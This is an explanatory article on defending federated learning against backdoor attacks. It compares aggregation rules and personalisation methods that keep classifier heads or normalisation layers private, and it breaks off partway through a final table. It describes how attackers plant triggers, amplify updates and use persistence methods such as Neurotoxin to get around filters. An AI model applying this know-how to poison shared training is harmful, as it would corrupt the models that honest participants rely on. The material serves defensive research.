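# Keeping client models out of aggregation as a defence against backdoors in federated learning

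## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and how does averaging spread it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the phones, hospitals or cars where they are stored. The participants, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the resulting parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a central server. The server combines the copies, usually by averaging, and sends the result back. The standard example is next-word prediction on phone keyboards, and hospitals can use the same method to train on medical images without pooling them.

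The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor by training its copy of the model to give a chosen label to any input that carries a hidden mark. Averaging then passes this behaviour on to everyone else. Most defences look for the backdoored copies. Isolation instead keeps some or all of each client's parameters out of the average, so that a client learns which features go with which label only from its own data.

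### One round of training

The usual averaging rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It is still the most widely used rule according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers. Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

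1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each picked client trains its copy on its own data, often for just a few passes.
3. Each client sends its new parameters to the server.
4. The server averages them, number by number, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

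Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ for the total across all clients in that round. A client with 600 of 1,000 examples has a weight of 0.6. A malicious client could overstate its $n_k$ to gain influence, so *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight.

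Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg therefore starts every client from the same model in every round. As a side effect, a given parameter does roughly the same job in every client's copy, so a change that one client makes to it will have much the same effect in the others.

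Clients' data usually differ in kind as well as in amount. Such data are called "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), and two forms of this difference matter for backdoors. Under label skew, clients hold different mixes of classes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of kangaroos, which live only in Australia or in zoos. Under domain skew, clients hold the same classes, but the examples look different. In winter, for instance, parked cars may be covered in snow in one client's images and bare in another's. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is its label, $P(y)$ differs between clients under label skew, and $P(x \mid y)$ differs under domain skew.

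### Triggers, attackers and measurements

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The label that the trigger produces is the target label. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the first study of backdoor attacks in federated learning, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a shared image classifier label green cars as birds while still classifying other images normally. They call this kind of trigger semantic because it is a natural feature of the scene. Other attacks stamp a small pattern of pixels onto the image. In both cases, training creates a link in the model between the trigger and the target label, called the malicious association.

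Papers differ in how much power they give the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give it full control of its own device. It chooses the training data and procedure, can alter the parameters before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round, but it can't control the server's averaging or what other clients do. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) assumes a weaker attacker that can tamper only with its own data. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as a deliberate worst case, an attacker that sees every honest update before submitting its own. Dao and colleagues set the share of attackers at 10% of clients, while *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 40%. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

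A backdoor attack is measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that get the target label, and by main-task accuracy, the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants main-task accuracy to be high too, because people are unlikely to deploy a model that visibly works badly.

An ASR also needs to be compared with a clean model's score. If a tenth of the test images are birds, a clean model will label about a tenth of the triggered images as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the same 10% when a simple pixel-pattern attack failed. Tan and colleagues count only misclassified inputs, so their clean models score close to zero.

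### Why the average carries the association

A single parameter is enough to show how averaging spreads a backdoor. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the trigger is in the image and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta$ be the weight from that feature to the target label, starting at 0. The attacker's model counts for a tenth of the average. The attacker takes part in every round and each time raises $\theta$ by 1 in its own copy.

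On an honest client's data the feature is always 0, since clean images never contain the trigger. The product of $\theta$ and the feature is then 0 as well, so $\theta$ has no effect on any prediction the client makes. Training leaves it alone for the same reason: the gradient for a weight in this layer is the prediction error times the feature, and that is 0. Honest clients return $\theta$ exactly as they received it, and the average is

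$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\theta_t + 0.1\,(\theta_t + 1) = \theta_t + 0.1$$

After 30 rounds, $\theta$ is 3 in every client's model, even for clients that have never seen the trigger. In a standard classifier, adding 3 to the target label's score multiplies its odds against any other label by $e^3$, or about 20. Averaging cuts each of the attacker's contributions to a tenth, but they accumulate because no update lowers $\theta$.

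For a weight that clean data do use, honest training might halve the unwanted part each round. The recursion then becomes $\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,(\theta_t/2) + 0.1\,(\theta_t + 1)$, which levels off at about 0.22 however long the attacker keeps going. If the attacker leaves, what remains halves every round, whereas the weight that clean data don't use stays at 3.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, use a similar argument about a single weight to explain why many backdoors fade after the attacker leaves. They argue that honest clients' updates erase a backdoor where honest training relies on the same weights. They then tested an attack that changed only weights that honest clients hardly change. On a next-word prediction task, its success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 11 for the ordinary version.

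In real networks, unlike in the example, most weights affect the output for many inputs. Word-prediction models come closest to the example. In the one that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the weights were for individual words, and a client updated only those for words in its own text, so the weights for a rare trigger phrase seldom changed.

For image models, the researchers found that building up a backdoor over many rounds was less effective. Averaging cancelled most of a malicious client's contribution, the rest soon faded from the shared model, and the attacker had to be selected often to make progress. The researchers' own attack enlarged the malicious update enough to survive averaging, which raised the success rate to almost 100% after a single round.

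Later measurements suggest that attackers can also implant a backdoor gradually, over many rounds. Dao and colleagues had 10% of clients attack whenever the server picked them, over 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A fixed pixel pattern, with no enlarged updates, reached an ASR of 58.2%, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and stayed above 50% for another 263 rounds of honest training. Triggers that the attacker had optimised against the model reached 97% to 100%.

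### Trigger, label, or both

The example assumes that the link between trigger and label causes the damage. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained models with FedAvg on two image collections with strong domain skew. Digits contains the ten digits from four sources, including handwriting and photographs. PACS contains seven kinds of object as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In some runs the malicious clients only added the trigger, in others they only changed labels, and in others they did both.

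| What malicious clients did | Digits: accuracy | Digits: ASR | PACS: accuracy | PACS: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.06% | 0.88% | 86.38% | 2.73% |
| Trigger only | 80.72% | 1.39% | 83.55% | 3.75% |
| Changed labels only | 76.02% | 10.23% | 74.70% | 22.01% |
| Trigger and changed labels | 81.99% | 99.39% | 85.76% | 100.00% |

Adding a trigger to training images without changing their true labels has almost no effect, because the trigger then appears with every class and predicts none of them.

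Changing the labels alone partly works, but it lowers accuracy by 6 points on Digits and by nearly 12 on PACS, which an operator would probably notice. Tan and colleagues attribute the partial success to overfitting, with the model treating ordinary image features as triggers. A simpler explanation may also fit. A model trained on many images with a false target label will predict that label more often on all images, whether or not they contain a trigger.

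When poisoned images carry both a trigger and a false label, the attack almost always succeeds, and accuracy stays within 0.1 points of the clean model on Digits and 0.6 on PACS. The trigger distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones, so the model can learn the false label for poisoned images with little loss of accuracy on clean ones.

The attack needs a reliable pairing of trigger and target label, and changing labels is only one way to create it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Every label is correct, so a defence that only looked for wrong labels would miss the attack.

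The pairing forms on the attacker's own device, so nobody else can prevent it. It reaches honest clients only when the parameters that store it enter their models, which makes the transfer the natural place to intervene. The experiment does not test this, because every row in the table comes from ordinary averaging. It also does not show which parameters store the pairing.

### Filter the updates, or stop sharing the parameters

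One response is to let clients send everything and have the server discard or limit whatever looks suspicious. This works best when honest updates are similar, because a malicious one then stands out. Fenaux and colleagues describe attacks by the distance between the typical malicious update and the typical honest one. They argue that any filter that lets training proceed must also let through a malicious update close enough to the honest ones. Malicious updates are harder to detect the more the honest clients differ, and *ProDiGy* (2025) makes the same point about non-IID data.

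Filters can even do harm when there is no attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, imagine an odd number of honest clients of whom about half hold the value +1 and the rest −1. The true average is near 0, but a median returns +1 or −1 and ignores almost half of the clients. They found the same thing in training. On handwritten digits split unevenly between clients, with nobody attacking, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and three well-known robust rules reached between 80% and 90%. Those models had in effect learned the two or three commonest digits. (A fourth rule, which limits how far each update can pull the average, lost nothing, so the problem does not affect every robust method.)

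Detection rates vary widely. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, Dao and colleagues found that FLAME, a well-known defence that clusters updates and removes outliers, caught 11.5% of the malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack. The ASR was 84.2%, higher than with no defence. Another filter, Multi-Krum, caught 83% and reduced the ASR to 12.2%, but the experimenters had given it the number of malicious updates to expect. Filtering is still improving. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence about each update and reports an average ASR of 1.51% over six attacks. But all such methods require access to individual updates, which some systems encrypt for privacy so that the server can recover only their sum.

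Isolation does not require the server to decide who is malicious. If $\theta$ in the example never enters the average, the attacker's copy reaches 30 after 30 rounds, while every honest copy stays at 0 because nothing in clean data moves it. Qin and colleagues tested this idea on models in which clients share only some of the parameters, and Tan and colleagues keep the entire classifying model on the client. Isolation protects an honest client only if the backdoor association is stored in the parameters kept local and the client does not learn the same association from its own data. A client that keeps $\theta$ local also keeps every useful weight in the same layer local, so the other clients learn nothing from those weights.

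## Which parts of a model can stay on the client?

Most methods that keep parameters on the client come from personalised federated learning, which researchers developed because one averaged model can perform badly for many clients when their data differ. *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) points out that some clients might do better by training alone, even on little data. Personalised methods give each client its own model for making predictions, but differ in how much of that model the other clients help to train.

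Ordinary FedAvg shares the most. Let $F_k(w)$ be the loss of client $k$, meaning the average error of the parameters $w$ on its own training data, and let $p_k$ be the client's weight in the average. FedAvg looks for one set of parameters that suits everyone as well as possible:

$$\min_w \sum_k p_k F_k(w)$$

All clients then predict with the same $w$.

### A shared model and a personal copy

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, give each client two complete models: a copy of the global model $w$ and a personalised model $v_k$. The clients can train the global model exactly as in FedAvg. Each client also fits its personalised model to its own data, with a penalty for moving away from the global one:

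$$\min_{v_k} F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2$$

Here $w^*$ is the best global model, and the squared term is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' parameters. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows the personalised model approaches the global one. Suppose a client's own data favour a value of 0 for some parameter, the global value is 3, and the client's loss is half the squared distance from 0. The personalised model's value is then $3\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.27 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

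In each round, a selected client receives the current $w$, trains a copy of it and sends the change back to the server. The client then takes a few training steps on its personalised model $v_k$, using the current $w$ in place of $w^*$. The personalised model never leaves the client.

pFedMe, which Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020) introduced in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, uses the same penalty but trains the global model differently:

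$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_{v_k}\left\{F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2\right\}$$

For a given $w$, the inner minimum is the lowest penalised loss that client $k$ can reach. This function of $w$ is called a Moreau envelope. Its gradient is $\lambda(w - v_k)$, so a training step moves $w$ towards the client's personalised model. In each round, the client copies $w$, then several times fits $v_k$ to a batch of data and moves the copy a little towards $v_k$. It sends the copy and keeps $v_k$. Each client's contribution to the global model in pFedMe therefore comes from its personalised model, unlike in Ditto, where the personalised models have no influence on the global model.

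Fine-tuning is simpler. The clients run FedAvg to the end, then each trains the finished model a little more on its own data, without sending anything to the server. This extra training usually has no penalty, but the result still depends on the global model because training starts from it. Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with the Ditto penalty, but found that training the global and personal models side by side tended to give a better result, particularly when an attack had corrupted the global model.

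Qin and colleagues class all of these methods as full model sharing, because what one client learns can reach every parameter of another client's model. They also include FedEM, in which all clients train several complete shared models and each client's only private parameters are the proportions in which it mixes them.

### Sharing only some of the layers

A full personal copy also takes up memory. Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, note that it doubles what each device must hold, which limits the size of the model. The alternative is to split one model into a shared part $u$ and a private part $v_k$:

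$$\min_{u,\,v_1,\dots,v_n} \sum_k p_k F_k(u, v_k)$$

The server sends out the shared part $u$, the client trains both parts, and only $u$ goes back. The client keeps the private part $v_k$ on its device for the next time the server selects it. Since no other client uses $v_k$, its size and design can differ between devices. The private part may consist of the first layers, the last layers, or adapters, which are small extra modules inserted between existing layers. Clients can train the two parts together or in turn, and Pillutla and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for the latter.

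Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*, keep only the batch normalisation layers private. These layers put features on a common scale. For each feature, the layer subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Real implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of examples. For predictions, the layer uses running averages stored during training.

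FedBN is for clients whose data look different, such as hospitals whose scanners produce images with different brightness and contrast. Suppose a feature has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 at one hospital, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 at another. A spot one standard deviation brighter than usual measures 120 at the first hospital and 60 at the second. If each hospital normalises with its own statistics, both values become 1 before the learned scale and shift. With the averaged statistics (mean 75, standard deviation 15), they become 3 and −1, so the next layer receives different inputs for the same kind of spot.

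The FedBN paper contains a similar toy example, in which two clients fit the same cosine curve but one has more widely spread inputs. Averaging both the model's weight and the normalisation scale gave a large error, but averaging only the weight while each client kept its own scale worked very well. In a full network, clients keep their normalisation layers and send all the others, including the classifier head, to the server for averaging.

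FedRep, the method of Collins and colleagues, keeps the classifier head private and shares the feature extractor. The idea is that clients can use the same features even when they attach different labels to them. If $\phi$ is the extractor and $h_k$ is the head of client $k$, the objective is

$$\min_\phi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \min_{h_k} F_k(h_k \circ \phi)$$

where $h_k \circ \phi$ means applying the extractor and then the head. The inner minimum requires each client to find the best head it can for the current extractor. That is feasible on little data because the head is small. A client that joins later can download the extractor and train only a head.

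### One FedRep round for two clients

Suppose two phones, A and B, predict how their owners will rate films. Each film has two scores, $x_1$ for action and $x_2$ for suspense, both measured relative to the average film. Owner A likes both, with ratings that follow $2(x_1 + x_2)$, while owner B dislikes both, with ratings that follow $-(x_1 + x_2)$. The extractor computes one feature, $\phi_1 x_1 + \phi_2 x_2$, and the head multiplies it by a single number $h$. For simplicity, assume the two scores are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error.

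1. The server sends both phones the current extractor, $\phi = (1, 0)$, which takes no account of suspense.
2. Each phone holds the extractor fixed and trains its head. The best heads are $h_A = 2$ and $h_B = -1$.
3. Each phone now holds its head fixed and takes one training step on the extractor, with a learning rate of 0.1. A gets $(1, 0.4)$ and B gets $(1, 0.1)$.
4. Both phones send their extractors and keep their heads. The server averages the extractors to $(1, 0.25)$, which starts the next round.

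The owners have opposite tastes, but both phones moved the extractor in the same direction, towards giving suspense as much weight as action. After a second round, the extractor is about $(0.95, 0.46)$. A single model trained for both phones would converge to $0.5(x_1 + x_2)$, which is too weak for A and has the wrong sign for B.

Client B's head never reaches client A, so B can affect A's predictions only by changing the feature that A's head receives. FedRep's server also gives every client the same weight in the average.

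### Sharing the head, a small module, or nothing

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Think Locally, Act Globally*, make the reverse choice in a method called LG-FedAvg. Each client keeps its own feature extractor $\ell_k$, and all clients share the upper layers $g$, which turn features into labels:

$$\min_{g,\,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n} \sum_k p_k F_k(g \circ \ell_k)$$

Clients train the two parts together and send only $g$. Liang and colleagues wanted to send fewer parameters and cope with unusual data. A client can also train its extractor to hide attributes such as race or gender. For data from a new device, the method runs each input through all the existing extractors and combines the results, so either the input must leave the new device or the extractors must leave theirs.

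If clients keep their feature extractors local and share the classifier head, a malicious client can change how features map to labels for others. The change affects another client only if that client's extractor responds to the trigger. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), clients shared classifier heads on top of a frozen extractor, and in one setting a backdoor reached an attack success rate of 54.71%, against a background rate of 0.42%.

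In DoBlock, the defence by Tan and colleagues, clients average only a small module that adjusts the style of an image, such as its brightness and texture, and each client keeps its entire classifying model to itself. In local-only training, clients share nothing, and each client minimises $F_k(v_k)$ by itself. Other clients then cannot plant a backdoor in its model, but it has only its own examples to learn from.

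| Arrangement | Shared through the server | Private | Where the client's feature-to-label mapping is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Whole model | Nothing | On all clients' data |
| Ditto, pFedMe | Whole global model | A personal copy of the whole model | On the client's data, with a pull towards the global model |
| Fine-tuning | Whole model, until joint training ends | The adapted copy | On all clients' data, then on the client's own |
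| FedBN | Everything except batch normalisation | Batch normalisation layers | On all clients' data |
| FedRep | Feature extractor | Classifier head | On the client's data only, using shared features |
| LG-FedAvg | Upper layers | Feature extractor | On all clients' data |
| DoBlock | Small style module | Whole classifying model | On the client's data only |
| Local-only training | Nothing | Whole model | On the client's data only |

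### A personal copy can still follow the average

Neither a Ditto client's personalised model nor a FedRep client's head ever leaves the client. But Ditto's penalty pulls every parameter in the personalised model towards its counterpart in the global model, while a FedRep head has no global counterpart.

The weight $\theta$ from the earlier example, which links the trigger to the target label, shows why this matters. Suppose the attacker has raised it to 3 in the global model. Clean data do not move it, so in a Ditto client's personalised model only the penalty acts on it. With a learning rate $\eta$, each training step is

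$$\theta_{\text{personal}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{personal}} - \eta\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{personal}} - 3)$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, each step closes 1% of the remaining gap. A personal weight that starts at 0 reaches about 1.9 after 100 steps and 2.98 after 500. A smaller $\lambda$ slows this down, but the end point is 3 for any $\lambda$ above zero. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero and would leave this one somewhat below 3. The earlier compromise values of 1.5 and 0.27 don't apply here because they were for a parameter that the client's data influenced, and the data have no influence on this one.

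The personalised model in pFedMe follows the global value of $\theta$ for the same reason. Fine-tuning has no penalty, but it starts with $\theta$ at 3, and training on clean data doesn't change it. In FedRep, $\theta$ belongs to the private head, so an honest client's copy stays at 0, as before. The effect of FedBN is harder to predict from the example. The weight is in the shared head and reaches 3, but the feature it multiplies has passed through the client's own normalisation layers, so that feature may be larger or smaller than on the attacker's device.

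### Most of these designs were not made for security

FedBN, FedRep, pFedMe and LG-FedAvg were designed for data that differs between clients, so each keeps private the part of the model where clients were expected to differ. A defender would keep private the part likely to store a malicious association. Both criteria select the head in FedRep, because clients who disagree about labels need their own heads and the head also maps features to labels. *FL-PLAS* (2025) uses the same split for security. Clients upload the extractor and keep the classifier, so that backdoored classifiers cannot contaminate honest ones. This defence is meant for cases where malicious clients may outnumber honest ones, which cause many filters to fail.

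Ditto is meant to resist attacks as well as to be fair between clients. But it measures robustness as the average test performance of honest clients after attacks such as random updates and wrong labels. A model with a backdoor could still score well on that measure.

Under domain skew, personalisation and backdoor defence favour opposite choices about which layers to keep private. To personalise well, a client would probably keep the layers that handle appearance private and share the head, much as FedBN does. DoBlock, which Tan and colleagues designed as a defence for domain-skewed data, shares the part that handles appearance and keeps the head private along with the rest of the classifying model.

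## What does a private classifier or private normalisation layer block?

A client with a private classifier head still gets its features from shared layers that the attacker helps train, so the head blocks only some backdoors.

### Three features and two heads

Suppose a shared extractor turns each image into three numbers that measure how much it looks like class A, how much it looks like class B, and how strongly the trigger appears. A clean image of class A becomes (1, 0, 0). The attacker wants class A images that carry the trigger to be labelled B.

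An honest client's head uses the class A feature as its score for A and the class B feature as its score for B, and gives the trigger feature no weight. If the trigger changes the features to (1, 0, 5), the honest head scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it still classifies the image as A. The attacker's head has learned to add the trigger feature to the score for B, so it scores A at 1 and B at 5 and classifies the image as B.

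Now suppose the extractor represents the trigger as evidence for class B, so the same image becomes (1, 3, 0). The honest client's head then predicts B by 3 to 1, although that client has never seen the trigger and no other client has changed the head.

| Features of the triggered image | Head | Score for A | Score for B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 5) | Clean | 1 | 0 | A |
| (1, 0, 5) | Learned trigger → B | 1 | 5 | B |
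| (1, 3, 0) | Clean | 1 | 3 | B |

More generally, let $f$ be the features of the clean image, $\delta$ the change that the trigger makes to them, and $a$ and $b$ the head's weights for the two classes. The head predicts B when

$$(b - a)\cdot(f + \delta) > 0$$

For the clean head, $b - a$ is (−1, 1, 0), and the clean image contributes −1. A change of (0, 0, 5) leaves this at −1, while a change of (0, 3, 0) raises it to 2. A clean private head therefore blocks a backdoor only if the shared layers keep the trigger mostly out of the features that the head uses to recognise the target class.

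Real heads start from small random weights, and training on clean data does not correct the weights on a feature that is always 0 in that data. A strong trigger feature could push an image into a wrong class, but that class would differ from client to client and would match the attacker's target only by chance. The attack success rate (ASR) does not count errors into non-target classes, so a low ASR does not prove that a model classifies triggered images correctly.

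FedRep shares the extractor and keeps the heads private, but it doesn't force the extractor to keep the trigger separate from the ordinary class B feature. The attacker's training moves triggered images towards any features that raise the score its own head gives B, including that one.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, examined this separation in ordinary training on one machine. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18, an image network, using CIFAR-10 photographs, then froze the extractor and trained only the head on clean images. This cut the ASR to below 5% for all four attacks they tried when at least 10% of the training images were poisoned. It did not help when only 0.5% or 1% were poisoned, with an average ASR of 89.9% before and 90.9% after. Plots of the features for one attack suggest why. At 10% poisoning, the triggered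 images lay clearly apart from the target class, but at 1% they were mixed in with it.

The head in this test started from its poisoned weights, which could explain part of the failure. But when the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised head and then trained every layer on clean data, the attack success rate still averaged 52.6% at the low poisoning rates.

### Six methods against one malicious client

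Qin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether personalised methods stop backdoors, with 600 experiments covering four attacks and six methods. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly between 100 clients. They also used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with each of 200 clients holding a different writer's characters. One malicious client took part in every tenth round, out of 1,000, and could tamper only with its own data.

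The BadNet attack adds a small pattern to the corner of the image, Blended adds a faint overlay of a Hello Kitty picture, and SIG adds a wave pattern across the whole image. The edge-case attack uses unusual real images, unaltered but falsely labelled, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes.

FedRep kept the Blended attack's success rate below 20% and those of the other attacks below 10%. FedBN, which keeps only the batch normalisation layers private, came second on CIFAR-10, keeping all four below 20% on ResNet-18. Full model sharing gave little protection. Under plain FedAvg, the Blended attack reached 97.5% on ResNet-18.

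pFedMe initially appeared safer than the other methods with full sharing. Qin and colleagues suspected that this was only because a client updates its copy of the global model less often during local training, which gives the attacker fewer chances to insert the trigger. When they increased the number of local passes through the data from three to six, the ASR rose by 15%.

The results for Ditto and fine-tuning match the earlier calculation for the single weight $\theta$, in which neither method removed the backdoor. In the experiments, cutting Ditto's penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the ASR only slightly and made training much slower. Fifty passes of fine-tuning did not lower the ASR.

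Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attacker, who controlled ten of the 100 clients and everything they did in training. They tried six established attacks:

| Method | What stays private | ASR across six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Nothing | 64–97% |
| Ditto | A personal copy of the whole model | 69–79% |
| FedBN | Batch normalisation layers | 28–59% |
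| FedRep | Classifier head | 13–28% |

FedRep again blocked the backdoor best, followed by FedBN, which was far less effective than in the earlier experiments. With ten classes, a model without a backdoor would score about 10% here, so FedRep blocked most of the effect in these tests but not all. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) also describes the protection from private heads in earlier image studies as partial.

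Fan and colleagues also tested whether the penalty in Ditto and pFedMe passes the backdoor on to the personalised models. Two of the attacks had success rates of 90% to 95% in the global models and 69% to 80% in the personalised ones. Removing the penalty reduced the rates in the personalised models to between 10% and 12%. Without the penalty, however, a client trains alone and learns nothing from the others.

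### The backdoor is present but has no effect

FedRep's shared extractor learned to recognise the trigger, even though the attack's success rates were low. Qin and colleagues found this by plotting the extractor's features for training images from the attacker and four honest clients. They used t-SNE, a technique that draws data with many dimensions on a flat page and keeps similar points together, and most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. The researchers conclude that the protection comes from the honest clients' heads, which never learned to connect that cluster with the target label.

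The plot is consistent with the case (1, 0, 5) in the example, where the trigger has its own feature. It can't confirm that case, because t-SNE distorts distances and a plot does not show what a head will predict.

Fan and colleagues tested the explanation by trying to revive the backdoor. They took models that had been attacked under FedBN or FedRep, froze the shared parameters, and trained only the private parameters for 15 steps on clean images and triggered images with the target label. As a control, they repeated the procedure on unattacked models.

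| Model | FedBN: ASR | FedRep: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 55–59% | 20–28% |
| After the attack, private parameters adapted to the trigger | 97–98% | 96–99% |
| Never attacked, then adapted | 10–11% | about 11% |

The ranges cover Neurotoxin, which changes only weights that honest clients hardly change, and an attack that keeps each malicious update close to the global model. In both cases, briefly adjusting the attacked models' private parameters was enough to raise the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100%. The shared parameters therefore already held most of the backdoor, which had stayed dormant because the private parameters did not respond to it.

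The argument needs this control to rule out the possibility that 15 steps were enough to plant a new backdoor, but the control's description is not entirely clear. According to the main text, the clean models went through a similar adaptation. The appendix says the control "trains the model solely on clean data", which could refer to the original training or to the adaptation. If the adaptation used no triggered images, an ASR of 10% would be unsurprising and would not rule out a new backdoor.

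An attacker can't normally retrain an honest client's private parameters, and Fan and colleagues call doing so impractical. They instead designed an attack whose trigger uses features that honest clients learn from their own data. But a client might collect triggered images by accident, for example if it gets training data from the internet. Its private head could then quickly learn to link the trigger to the attacker's target label, because the extractor already detects the trigger.

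### Why private normalisation layers are less dependable

FedBN clients share the classifier head, so any protection must come from changes to the features before they reach it. Qin and colleagues suggest that this happens because clients with different data have different normalisation layers, and a signal that passes through the attacker's layers may not pass through another client's.

Suppose the trigger puts a feature 2 standard deviations above its mean on every device. With a learned scale of $\gamma = 2$ and a learned shift of $\beta = -1$, the attacker's layer outputs 3. An honest client's layer with $\gamma = 0.4$ and the same $\beta$ outputs −0.2. Many networks, including the small one in these experiments, then replace negative values with 0, so the trigger signal doesn't reach the later layers. It would reach them if the honest client's $\gamma$ were also close to 2.

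Honest training doesn't specifically reduce $\gamma$ to suppress the trigger, because clean data don't contain it. The protection is a side effect of differences between clients, so it should shrink when their data are alike. Qin and colleagues tested this by giving every client the same mix of CIFAR-10 classes. The Blended attack then succeeded more often against FedBN, and on ResNet-18 FedBN gave no protection.

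In a further test, clients kept only half of each normalisation layer private. When they kept the learned scale and shift and shared the running averages of the mean and variance, the ASR was even lower than under full FedBN. When they shared the scale and shift and kept the running averages, the ASR rose to 90% on ResNet-18. Keeping the scale and shift private thus seems to matter more than keeping the running averages private. Both variants lost some accuracy on ResNet-18, but the first lost less.

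Private heads also protect less when data are evenly divided among clients. With ten malicious clients, Fan and colleagues measured an ASR of 92% to 94% under FedBN with even data and 55% to 59% with uneven data. Under FedRep, the ASR was about 95% with even data and 20% to 28% with uneven data. A possible explanation, based on the three-feature example, is that clients with the same mix of classes train similar heads, so an extractor that moves triggered images into class B for the attacker's head will probably do so for the others as well. If so, a hospital network whose members see similar patients would get less protection from private heads than the usual experiments on uneven data suggest.

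### Replacing the head after training

A client can also get a clean head after ordinary federated training. In Simple-Tuning, a defence that Qin and colleagues propose, each client resets the head of the finished model to random weights and retrains it on local data, keeping all other layers fixed. This needs little computation because the client trains only the last layer, for ten passes through its data.

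To see whether the reset matters, the researchers compared this with training the existing head for longer. These are the success rates for models trained with FedAvg on CIFAR-10:

| Network and attack | Original model | Existing head trained further | Head reset and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNet | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, BadNet | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
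| Small network, Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

Further training of the existing head made almost no difference, as the single-weight example would suggest. A reset removes the learned value. Because the two procedures differ mainly in the head's starting weights, their different results are good evidence that much of the backdoor is in the poisoned head.

The classifier head does not carry all of the backdoor. On ResNet-18, the new head was never trained on a triggered image with a false label, yet it gave the target label to 47.2% of images with the Blended trigger. Random starting weights would have spread the errors over many classes, so the frozen layers must have placed many triggered images close to the target class, as in the case (1, 3, 0).

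This also fits Min and colleagues' findings on rare triggers, since only 0.55% of all training images in these experiments were poisoned. The comparison is loose because half of the malicious client's own images carried the trigger, and that client made up a tenth of the participants whenever it took part.

FedRep did better than Simple-Tuning against the same kind of attack, keeping the Blended trigger's success rate below 20%. A possible reason, which none of the experiments tests directly, is that under FedAvg the attacker trains the extractor against the same head as everyone else. The attacker can therefore train it to move triggered images towards the features that honest clients' training has tied to the target class. Under FedRep the attacker has only its own head to train against, and on uneven data that head may differ a good deal from the others.

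### When most clients are malicious

The *FL-PLAS* defence splits the model as FedRep does, but each client trains the head and the extractor together instead of in turn, and the server gives more weight to extractors from clients with more data.

The idea for the defence came from an experiment in which the researchers trained a clean model and a backdoored one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used LeNet, a small early network. They cut both models into extractor and classifier and recombined the parts, with these success rates:

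| | Clean extractor | Poisoned extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classifier | 10% | 10% |
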